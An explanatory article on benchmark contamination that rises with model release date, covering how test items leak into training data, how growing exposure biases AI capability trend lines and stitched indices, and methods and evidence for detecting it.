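# Benchmark contamination that rises with model release date, and its effect on trends in AI progress

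## What it means for a test to age as newer models are trained

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models largely on text from the public web. The later a developer gathers that text, the more likely it is to include the test. Scores can therefore rise with release date because newer models are more able, because they trained on more of the items, or both. The slope of a trend line fitted to those scores may then reflect more than the pace of progress, even though the items stay the same from year to year.

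GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in October 2021. GPT-3 cannot have trained on any of them because OpenAI released it the year before, but newer models can encounter them in their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a new family of open models and a search of their training data for benchmark items. The search found 5,218 matches with GSM8K's test questions in 966 documents. (A match pairs one document with one question, so a much-copied question counts many times.) The team deleted those documents before training, but some of GSM8K may have remained because the search could not find reworded or translated questions.

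A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no new text entered its training data. GPT-3's cutoff falls before GSM8K was published, and K2-Horizon's falls years after. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Exposure is a broader term for how much of a benchmark appeared in a model's training, in any form. Two models that take the same test can differ in exposure, which causes problems for trend lines.

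A test's age alone does not determine how much a model has been exposed to it. The K2 Team's search found no matches for AIME 2025, a recent mathematics contest, or for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023.

### How items reach training data

The simplest way for a test to enter training data is as a direct copy. People who build a test post its files so that others can use them, and programs that collect web text pick the files up. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that other people soon repost a new test in repositories, forums and derived datasets. A developer who wants to leave the test out then has to find many copies.

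Test questions also appear on pages about the test, such as blog posts, teaching notes and worked solutions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, give some idea of how common this is for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They entered the opening of 513 MMLU questions into a search engine and flagged a question when the top five result snippets contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. They call this a contamination rate, which is too strong, because it measures what a search engine could find and doesn't show which of those pages any model trained on. It is still a useful estimate of how many questions models could have encountered in training, and probably a low one, since it covers only five snippets per question.

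A model can also train on the sources used to write a test's questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private clinical genomics test built from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports were on the web, and a model trained on them can recall the link between symptoms and gene without working it out.

Reworded question sets are a fourth route, and the best-documented accident of this kind happened during the training of a model named Soofi S. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team prepared paraphrased questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German, for the later stages of training. The team meant to use only the portions that benchmark makers set aside for training, but GPQA has no such portion. Its makers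 publish the whole test as a single file, which carries the default label "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face. The team's software relied on that label and treated the test as training data. Three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, were included by the same mistake.

The team had all of its own data and watched the scores throughout training, but saw no sign of the leaked questions. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while the coding test HumanEval gained 18.3 points and the science part of MMLU gained 9.0. Outsiders found the leaked questions by reading the published dataset, and it remains unknown how many of GPQA Diamond's 11 points came from them. Someone outside a closed company, with only one final score, would be much less able to detect such inflation. The case is also a reason for caution about the K2 Team's clean result for GPQA Diamond, because a search for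 shared word sequences is weakest against reworded questions like these.

Hidden tests can leak too, though the evidence for this is weaker. An evaluator who runs private questions through a company's model over the internet gives the company those questions. Anthropic's Transparency Hub says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. A hidden test could therefore enter the training data if an evaluator were careless with a setting, though this doesn't show that any has. Al-Lawati and colleagues also name distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. If the first model was exposed to the test items, the second can learn them from its output.

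Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to the remedy that each one escapes.

| Type | What the model has had access to | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, verbatim, reworded or translated | Withholding the test; removing copies from training data |
| Derivative | The documents from which somebody wrote the item | Control over sources; items that need several sources combined |
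| Temporal | The outcome that settles the item | Items still unresolved at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | Many examples of the same pattern | Altered or regenerated items |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Isolating and cleaning the test environment; reading the logs |

Their main claim is that withholding a test prevents only the direct type of contamination. This matters for trend lines because a private test is the usual response to doubts about a public one. The table also includes a type unrelated to training. A model that can search the web or look through files may find the answer during the test, whatever its training cutoff. Early chatbots had no such tools, so answers acquired this way can also raise the later points on a trend line.

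It is less certain how well the scheme works when others apply it. Two outside coders used it on model documentation, evaluation reports and benchmark papers, and they often disagreed about whether the acquired type was relevant to a document. They mostly agreed that the documents did not address the derivative, temporal and distributional types. None of the 38 documents covered all five types, so a reader of a published score can seldom tell which types of contamination could have affected it.

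Two further terms overlap the categories in the table. Soft contamination is training on text that matches test items in meaning but not word for word. Angulo and colleagues classify reworded items as direct contamination, although they note that other writers use "soft contamination" for the distributional type. Training on the test task is training on material of the same kind or format as a benchmark, without its actual items. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to show, since a model trained on thousands of arithmetic word problems may simply have become good at solving them.

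### Why exposure tends to grow, and what can reduce it

Copies of a test accumulate as it ages because people repost it far more often than they take it down, developers reuse old collections of web text, and new datasets include older ones. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, observes that contamination cannot be undone and that the risk compounds as a benchmark ages. Discussion of the test also accumulates, as do reworded versions, since developers who make them may publish them for others to use. Temporal contamination is different, because the answer to a forecasting question does not exist until the event happens. After that, every newly trained model may know it.

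Developers can reduce contamination by filtering their training data. The K2 Team's tool looks for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a document shares with a test item, gives rare sequences more weight, and deletes the whole document when the overlap is close enough. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. That is reasonable for the team's own results, but it doesn't help an outsider who later runs the model on one of the other benchmarks and adds the score to a trend.

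Word-matching filters can also miss test items that have been reworded, and this problem grows as developers train on more machine-written text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that 841 documents per billion tokens of ordinary web text shared a ten-word sequence with a test item, compared with 735 in versions rewritten by language models. The drop suggests that rewriting does not multiply leaked items, but rewriting also breaks up ten-word sequences, so the rate would also fall if some items had survived in new words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues more generally that deleting exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and samples distilled from other models.

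Test publishers can help keep their questions out of training data by adding a canary, a unique marker string, to the test files. Developers can then search for the string and drop every document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and whoever copied the questions also copied the string. A blog post that walks through one problem rarely includes it. Publishers can also encrypt the files, put them behind an access form, or keep them private, as M-GATE does with its test set.

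Exposure therefore doesn't necessarily rise with each new model. A 2026 model whose training data was carefully filtered may have been trained on fewer word-for-word GSM8K problems than a 2023 model whose data wasn't. There are good reasons to expect exposure to rise generally over time, but the size of the increase has to be measured for each test.

### Training cutoff and release date

Trend lines usually plot scores against release dates, which are widely known, but a model's exposure to a test depends on when its training data ends. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) lists the cutoffs that developers state for eight current models. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which it released four months later, on September 3 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The stated cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5 is June 2026, and Anthropic's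 *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated September 22, about three months later.

Whether a model could have trained on a test depends on the model's training cutoff, not its release date. A test published in July 2026 came out before both models were released but after their cutoffs, so neither could have trained on it. Li and colleagues rely on this by drawing their 25 tasks from biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026. These tasks are fresh items, meaning they were written or published after a model's training cutoff.

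It would hardly matter whether models were dated by release or by training cutoff if every model came out four months after its cutoff, since the whole trend line would just shift in time. But the eight stated cutoffs span nine months, from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, even though Li and colleagues tested the models side by side. The four open-weight models have cutoffs between September 2025 and January 2026, while the four closed models have cutoffs between March and June 2026. On a public test released in February 2026, the closed models could therefore benefit from exposure to the test in addition to any advantage in ability.

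The cutoff is therefore the better date to use, but developers do not always report it consistently. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives each model a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which its knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" for the full range of its data. A spring 2026 version of the page lists these as August 2025 and January 2026 for a model that seems to be Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, however, gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data. An analyst sorting test items by whether they appeared before or after the training cutoff would classify five months of items differently depending on which page they used.

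The time between a test's publication and a model's training cutoff helps indicate how much the model was exposed to the test. People keep writing online about a month's events long after the month ends, so a test published just before the cutoff will have left few traces in the training data. Exposure probably builds up gradually over the months or years after publication.

A single cutoff date also describes modern training poorly. After the main phase of training on web text, developers continue with curated examples, many of them written by other models. For the later training of K2-Horizon, the K2 Team used the then newly released Kimi K3 to write both tasks and worked solutions. If the model that writes the examples has a later cutoff, they can expose the new model to material more recent than its own web text. Li and colleagues warn that stated cutoffs do not rule out exposure through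 such data, and Angulo and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify self-reported cutoffs. Many older models on a trend line may have no stated cutoff at all.

### Saturation and faulty items

An old test can mislead for reasons unrelated to contamination. One is saturation, when top models score so close to a test's maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The next model can gain at most two points, however much better it is. Such a high score is not by itself a sign of contamination, since a capable model can reach it without having seen the problems in training.

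Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, keep the two apart in a formula for how well a single item tells models apart:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal and shrinks as the item becomes too easy or too hard. The last term, z, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far training data or deliberate tuning to the test has exposed the item. Saturation drives the first factor towards zero and contamination drives the second, so either alone can ruin an item. Esposito and Zhang assume this formula and derive its consequences without fitting it to scores. The formula also ties z to the item alone, which omits what matters most for a trend line, the variation in contamination between models. The same GSM8K problem was uncontaminated for GPT-3 and may be heavily contaminated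 for a model trained in 2026.

Faulty items, such as those with a wrong answer key, a missing condition, or two defensible answers, are present from the first day and do not depend on when a model was trained. They lower the score a flawless solver can reach. If 4 answer keys in 100 are wrong, a flawless solver scores 96, and scores that level off there look like stalled progress when the test can no longer measure improvement. Faults can also expose contamination. A model that scores 99 on that test must have given at least three of the wrong answers in the key, most likely because it was trained on the key.

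Saturation flattens a benchmark's trend line near the maximum score, and faulty items make it flatten sooner. Exposure to the test during training can raise scores well before then, but it steepens the trend only if later models have had more exposure than earlier ones, since an equal lift for every model would leave the slope unchanged. Suppose the best score on a public test has risen by ten points a year. Some of those points reflect ability, but an unknown share may come from the test appearing in more and more of the training data.

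## How rising exposure biases a trend line

A small statistical model shows how far rising exposure would distort such a trend, and when it would do no harm. A good starting point is the equation behind one of the best-known long trend lines. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. Researchers call this a stitched index, because no model took all the tests and the models that took several of them link the tests together. The equation is:

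score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes difficulty, and it is low when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard items. With α = 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the difficulty, 73% if it is one unit above, and 88% if it is two units above.

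Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 published scores by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. They therefore fixed one benchmark, a 2019 set of sentence puzzles called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The fit does not use dates. They estimated the trend afterwards by drawing a line through the models that set a new capability record when they were released.

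### Adding exposure to the equation

The equation has no place for exposure. Suppose, purely as an illustration that goes beyond anything in the paper, that exposure adds a term E:

score = σ(α(C − D + E))

An E of 0.4 means that exposure to the test during training raises a model's score as much as 0.4 units of real capability would. E depends on both the model and the test, so the same model can have an E of 0.4 on an old test and 0 on a new one.

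Converting each score s into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), undoes the S-curve and gives α(C − D + E), where C is capability, D is the test's difficulty and E is exposure. D is constant on a fixed test. If capability rises by g units a year and exposure by e units a year, a straight line fitted to the log-odds divided by α rises by g + e units a year. For example, if capability grows by 0.5 units a year and exposure by 0.1, the trend line rises by 0.6.

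If every model has the same exposure, e is zero and the slope is correct. An E of 0.4 for all of them only makes the test look 0.4 units easier than it is. Even a heavily leaked test can therefore give the right rate of progress. Growing leakage makes the rate wrong, even when there is little of it. Falling exposure makes the trend line understate progress, which could happen if developers filter the test out of newer training data more thoroughly than they used to.

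Xiao and Cheng (2026) argue in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that contamination shared by all models raises every score without changing their order. They ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrased questions, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but a trend line also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores. If each newer model is both more capable and more exposed, contamination widens those gaps without changing the order.

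### How the error travels between tests

A stitched index adds another problem because it uses each model's results to estimate how hard the next test is. In an invented example with α = 1 throughout, three models released a year apart have true abilities of 0, 1 and 2. Old test A has difficulty 0, and fresh test B has difficulty 2. Only model 2 trained on test A's items, so its E on that test is 0.4.

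| Model | True ability | Score on A | Score on B | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 80% (73% without exposure) | 27% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2 | not taken | 50% | 2.4 |

An analyst who doesn't know about the exposure starts with test A, fixing its difficulty at 0. Model 2's score of 80% on that test implies an ability of 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. Model 2 then scores 27% on test B, as expected of a model whose ability is one unit below the test's difficulty. The analyst therefore estimates B's difficulty at 2.4, when it is really 2. Model 3 scores 50% on B, which implies an ability equal to B's difficulty, so the analyst estimates its ability at 2.4 as well.

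Model 3's estimate is wrong by the full 0.4, even though it never took the old test and trained on neither test. Estimates for the newest models can be wrong even when they take a clean test, if the analyst worked out that test's difficulty from a model with an inflated score on another test. A later test linked through model 3 would have the same error.

The apparent pace of progress also changes in the example. The models' true abilities rise by one unit a year, but their fitted abilities rise by 1.4 in the first year and 1.0 in the second. The index would therefore show a slowdown when the clean test arrived, even though the models kept improving at the same rate.

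The error passed down the chain comes from the difference between model 2's exposure on the two tests. If model 2 had also trained on B's items, with the same E of 0.4, it would have scored 35% on B. The analyst would then have found the correct difficulty for B and the correct ability for model 3, both 2. Only model 2's estimate would have been wrong, but the false slowdown would have been worse, with the estimated gain per model falling from 1.4 to 0.6.

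More links between the tests also reduce the error. Suppose model 1 also takes test B and scores 12%. No set of abilities now fits all five scores exactly, so a least-squares fit to the log-odds spreads the mismatch across the scores and puts the three models at 0.1, 1.3 and 2.2. Measured growth from model 1 to model 3 is now 2.1 units, compared with 2.4 without the extra score and a true value of 2. The real index has over seven scores per model on average, so one leaked test should distort growth far less than in the three-model chain. The extra links help much less if most of the older tests leaked in the same way. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem (2026)*, an audit of the records that forecasters rely on, lists uncertainty in linking benchmarks as one of three bottlenecks, along with thin overlap between capability and resource data and heavy dependence on a few sources.

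In the real index, the slopes are also estimated, so exposure can bias a test's slope instead of the ability estimates. Suppose exposure to one test rises in proportion to ability, so that E is always a tenth of C. The scores are then the same as those from a test with a 10% steeper slope and no exposure. If the other tests are clean, the fit can attribute the whole effect to that slope, leaving the ability estimates unchanged. This can't happen for WinoGrande, because its slope is fixed at 1, so the same pattern there would stretch the entire scale by 10%, including the yearly trend. Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks in WinoGrande's place and found that the estimates changed very little, which is evidence against a large error specific to WinoGrande.

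### Why the effect shrinks near the ceiling

The S-curve is steepest in the middle and almost flat at the top, so the same exposure adds fewer points as scores approach 100%. With α = 1, an E of 0.4 raises a score of 50% to 60%, 95% to 96.6%, and 99% to 99.3%.

A saturated test has little effect, good or bad, on the top of the index. A rise from 99% to 99.3% still corresponds to 0.4 units of ability, but Ho and colleagues fitted scores, not log-odds, and a least-squares fit to scores gives little weight to points on the flat part of the curve. On tests with the same slope, a score of 95% has roughly a twenty-eighth of the influence on a model's estimated capability that a score of 50% has. Exposure matters most on tests where the leading models score in the middle of the range, because the index depends on those tests to tell the models apart.

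This all assumes, for convenience, that exposure acts like extra ability. A model might instead memorise a fixed share of the answers and work out the rest. If it memorises a tenth of them, a score of 73% becomes 76%, equivalent to an E of only 0.14, but a score of 1% on a very hard test becomes 11%, equivalent to an E of 2.5. The benefit still vanishes as scores approach 100%, but no longer as they approach zero, so a small leak from a new and difficult test could make a weak model look far stronger than it is.

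In addition to their formula for single items, Esposito and Zhang give an equation for scores that includes contamination: s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. In their result about aging tests, they hold ξ fixed and show that scores become noisier as B falls. This noise scatters the points more widely around a trend line. The line tilts only if ξ grows with release date, a case their result does not cover.

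### What is at stake in the published trend

Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If exposure on the linking tests had grown by 0.05 units a year, the true rate would be 0.50. On a test with α = 1 and scores near 50%, 0.05 units is little more than one percentage point, which would be very hard to notice in one year's results. If exposure had grown by 0.1 units a year, the true rate would be 0.45. The confidence interval does not account for this kind of error, because a bias that grows steadily with date changes the slope of the line without adding scatter around it.

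The error for a single model can be larger than the error in the trend. To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related a model's score, C, to its time horizon as measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In the fitted relation, the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), so an error of 0.4 units, as in the invented example, would multiply the implied horizon by 4.4.

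When Ho and colleagues refitted the model after dropping random sets of benchmarks, the median slope was 0.54, so the trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. This check would detect a few bad benchmarks, but not a general rise in exposure, which every subset would share.

They also compared benchmarks on which AI companies had publicly reported a score with benchmarks on which none had, to test whether developers optimise for the ones they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported set, roughly a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against a large effect. However, the test compares average levels, and the slope of the trend is affected only if the gap grew over time. They also excluded every benchmark from before 2024 to keep the two sets similar in difficulty, which removed the benchmarks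 that have had the longest time to leak.

A change in the rate of progress is even harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line whose slope could change once, and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just under the twofold threshold they had set. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

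Exposure could have biased this result in either direction. If it grew by 0.05 units a year throughout, true progress rose from 0.302 to 0.639 units a year, a 2.1-fold acceleration, and contamination hid part of the speed-up. If exposure began to grow only in 2024, some of the apparent acceleration was not real progress. To explain all of the acceleration, exposure growth would have had to jump by 0.337 units a year, or about 8 points a year on a mid-range test with α = 1. It seems unlikely that contamination alone caused a jump that large, though a smaller contribution is plausible.

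Later data show the faster pace continuing. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the paper's authors work, maintains a public version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

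Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in this index, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests, but none in WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The obvious explanation is that reasoning models really are better. Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The same pattern would also appear if training on the test task had increased for some kinds of test and not for others. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its steady trend is weak evidence for either explanation.

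For the same reason, agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI treats a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024 as consistent with the acceleration in the index. That makes a fault in one particular benchmark less likely, but a change in training that favoured both sets of tasks would raise both trend lines.

Developers have begun to use such trends in safety decisions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the model's trajectory on the capabilities index among its evaluations of autonomy. Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". If such a judgement relies on the slope of an index, growing exposure could cause a false alarm, and a switch to cleaner tests could delay a warranted one.

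### Why dates cannot separate ability from exposure

Exposure cannot be estimated directly by adding dates to the statistical model. Ability should rise with the AI model's release date, difficulty may change with the item's date, and exposure should rise with the gap between the two dates. But the gap is the release date minus the item's date, so once any two of these three values are known, the third adds no information.

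Suppose ability grows by 0.55 units a year, newer items lower scores by the equivalent of 0.30 units for each year later they were written, and exposure has no effect. Now suppose instead that ability grows by 0.45, newer items lower scores by only 0.20, and exposure adds 0.10 for each year the model is newer than the item. Both accounts predict the same score for every model on every item, so more data cannot show which is correct. For example, under both accounts, a model released two years after the starting year gains 1.10 units on an item from the starting year and 0.80 on an item written a year later. Demographers face the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year.

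Sorting models into exposed and clean groups by date avoids the exact tie but often fails in practice. Xiao and Cheng tried this before turning to paraphrases. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, every model was newer than nine of the benchmarks, which left no clean models for comparison on those nine. In a larger set of 69 models, the clean ones were few, old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was unreliable because its sign depended on the weighting: it was +1.724 when the items counted equally and −0.777 when the more precise estimates counted for more. They got a stable, positive estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the models' dates, where exposed and clean models overlapped in ability.

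#### A step at the cutoff

One way to separate the effects of exposure and ability is to check whether scores on an item jump for models whose training cutoff falls after its publication. Models with earlier cutoffs have had no exposure to the item, while later ones may have. There is no particular reason to expect ability to jump at the same point.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities (2026)* applies this idea to AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. It uses log-odds on MATH-500, an older test, as a proxy for ability, and adds a term to account for possible exposure in models released after AIME 2025 came out. Across 90 results, models released after February 6, 2025 did somewhat better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

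The design probably underestimates any real effect. It divides models by release date, so some of the "exposed" group must have had training cutoffs before the contest. Exposure also builds up gradually, so even a well-placed step can capture only the start of the effect. If exposure to MATH-500 was growing too, the scores used for comparison also rose, which hid part of the difference. On the other hand, models released after the contest may have trained harder on contest mathematics in general, which the design would mistake for exposure to AIME 2025.

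#### Difference-in-differences

Another approach compares changes instead of levels. It uses an older and a newer model and two groups of items, one of which may have leaked. From the older model to the newer one, the log-odds on the clean items change by α times the growth in ability. On the possibly leaked items, they change by the same amount plus the growth in exposure. Subtracting the first change from the second leaves only the growth in exposure.

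*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles (2024)* uses the method to measure what a model memorises during training. It explicitly assumes that, without the training in question, performance on both groups would have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

The assumption can fail simply because one group is harder. A model that improves from ability 0 to 1 goes from 50% to 73% on items of difficulty 0, but only from 12% to 27% on items of difficulty 2. The easier group gains 8 percentage points more, which an analyst could mistake for an effect of exposure. The two gains are equal in log-odds, so working in log-odds solves this problem when the S-curve is right and the groups have the same α. It does not help if newer models improved more at one kind of task than at the other.

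Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *OpenGameEval*, using tasks in which AI agents build or change video games. The solutions to 38 tasks are public, and those to another 46 are withheld. Across four model families, the gap between the two groups changed by −1.0 percentage points from the older to the newer model (95% interval −6.9 to +5.0). The researchers found no consistent sign that newer models had improved more on either group. But three of the families gained only about 6 points per generation overall, so the interval doesn't rule out an exposure effect nearly as large as that gain.

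Turkel and colleagues note that the comparison cannot detect contamination that both generations share. Shared contamination is a concern when measuring how good the models are, but it matters little for a trend line.

#### Parallel test forms

The last approach gives the same model two versions of a test, the original and a new form that measures the same skill, so ability is the same on both. The difference in log-odds between them is α(E + D′ − D), where D and D′ are the difficulties of the original and new forms. If the two forms are equally hard, this difference is αE, the effect of exposure.

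Paraphrased questions often differ in difficulty from the originals. When Xiao and Cheng compared the two on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. They corrected for this by subtracting the gap of a model known to be clean. Comparing originals with paraphrases also fails to detect contamination in a model that trained on reworded questions, as Soofi S did. In Xiao and Cheng's data, models deliberately trained on the paraphrased test showed no advantage on the original wording and so passed as clean. Comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written questions did reveal the contamination.

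To correct a trend line, an analyst would need to measure this gap for models from across the whole period, then subtract only its yearly growth from the slope. That growth can't be estimated from a single model, even one that is clearly contaminated.

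## Direct evidence: test items in training data and in model output

Researchers can also look for exposure directly, by searching the text that models train on or by checking whether a model writes out test items that its prompt did not contain. Few companies publish their training data, so most searches cover public collections of web text that resemble it.

### Searching web text for test questions

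In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable for exact matches and looked in it for the questions of 24 benchmarks. Scanning all of it for every query would take too long, so they built an FM-index, a type of index that biologists use to search DNA.

The index starts from a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the characters that follow. All the places where a phrase begins are then next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The full list would take several times as much space as the text, so an FM-index keeps only a sample of it, plus a compressed record of the character just before each position.

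The program can search backwards using only that record. To find "ana" in "banana", it starts with the last letter of the phrase. Three positions begin with "a", and the characters before them are "n", "n" and "b", so "na" occurs twice. Both have an "a" in front, so "ana" also occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the text, and the index is less than half the size of the text.

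For each test question, Xu and colleagues took stretches of 50 characters, moving forward one word at a time, and calculated what share of them occurred anywhere in a corpus. They call a question "dirty" if the share is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is between 20% and 80%, and "clean" below that. (For reading tests they searched for the passage instead of the question.)

They compared the Pile, a text collection that ends in 2020, with DCLM-baseline, which ends in 2022, and with two raw web crawls from early 2025. The table shows the share of dirty items for eight of the benchmarks.

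| Benchmark (year published) | Pile, 2020 | DCLM-baseline, 2022 | Crawl of January 2025 | Next crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (2016) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (2018) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| OpenBookQA (2018) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| MMLU (2020) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| HumanEval (2021) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K (2021) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
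| GPQA (2023) | 0% | 0% | 0.89% | 2.0% |
| AIME 2024 (2024) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The share of dirty items was higher in DCLM-baseline than in the Pile for 14 of the 24 benchmarks and lower for none. Among the heavily affected tests, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had the largest proportional rise. Xu and colleagues report 17 times more dirty entries, but the percentages in their table imply about 23 times as many.

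Some of this difference is due to the size of the datasets, not the two years between the collections. DCLM-baseline is about 13 times the size of the Pile, and a question counts as dirty if even one copy of it appears in the dataset. A larger sample of the same web would therefore contain more of every test, even if nobody had posted anything new.

The zeros for AIME 2024 and GPQA were unavoidable because neither test existed in 2022. The 2025 crawl contains questions from both, which shows that new tests reach the web within a year or so, but it has only three of the 30 AIME 2024 questions and four of the 448 GPQA questions. The AIME questions came from a site that publishes the contest's papers. At least one of the GPQA questions came from a blog post that quoted it, with permission, as a sample.

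#### Why the 2025 crawl looks cleaner

The 2025 crawl has a lower share of dirty items than DCLM-baseline on 11 benchmarks and a higher share on seven. On the other six, both corpora are at zero. If tests simply accumulated on the web, the 2025 crawl should instead be the dirtiest corpus. Xu and colleagues suggest that DCLM-baseline often has the higher share because it is larger and draws on the best pages from a decade of crawls, while the 2025 corpus is a single unfiltered crawl. Developers combine many crawls, so a low share in one doesn't mean that a model trained in 2025 had less exposure to the test.

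The seven benchmarks with more dirty items in the 2025 crawl all date from 2021 or later, whereas the 11 with fewer are older or, like MMLU-Pro, reuse older questions. This fits a gradual build-up in which the old tests had already spread by 2022 and the newer ones had barely begun to. Counting suspicious items as well as dirty ones makes the split more even, with 11 benchmarks higher in the 2025 crawl and 12 lower. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the combined count rose from 2 to 188 out of 880.

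But a single crawl is a poor guide to the state of the web at that date. The two crawls from early 2025 were only weeks apart, yet the share of dirty items in SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between them, while the share for GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%. One page can cause such a swing. Most of the GSM8K matches in January came from a single dataset on Hugging Face. It did not include the correct answers, and its makers had deliberately put errors into the solutions to see whether models would notice.

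In general, answers were missing more often in the new crawl. Xu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort the dirty items by what appeared near the question. The correct answer appeared in its original form for 82.6% of them in DCLM-baseline, but only 58% in the January 2025 crawl. A question without its answer can still help a model, but probably less. These corpora therefore provide good evidence that tests spread after publication, but the evidence is too noisy to estimate how much exposure grows per year.

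HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short programming problems, hardly appears in any of the four corpora, yet some recent models can write out most of it from memory.

### Getting base models to recite a test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, tests four base models for this kind of recall. "Benchleaking" is the team's word for contamination with a benchmark's own items. A base model is a language model that has finished the main phase of training on text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions, and it continues whatever text it receives.

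The team gave each model a few solved examples followed by one test question, a standard way to test a base model. The testing software normally cuts off the output once the answer is complete, but the team let the model keep writing up to a fixed length. It usually went on to write more questions in the same format. The team then compared those questions with the rest of the benchmark's test set, excluding everything that had been in the prompt.

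Some results leave little doubt that models were trained on test items. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved HumanEval's problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70, in order and word for word, with the benchmark's own solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble". After one question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test exactly.

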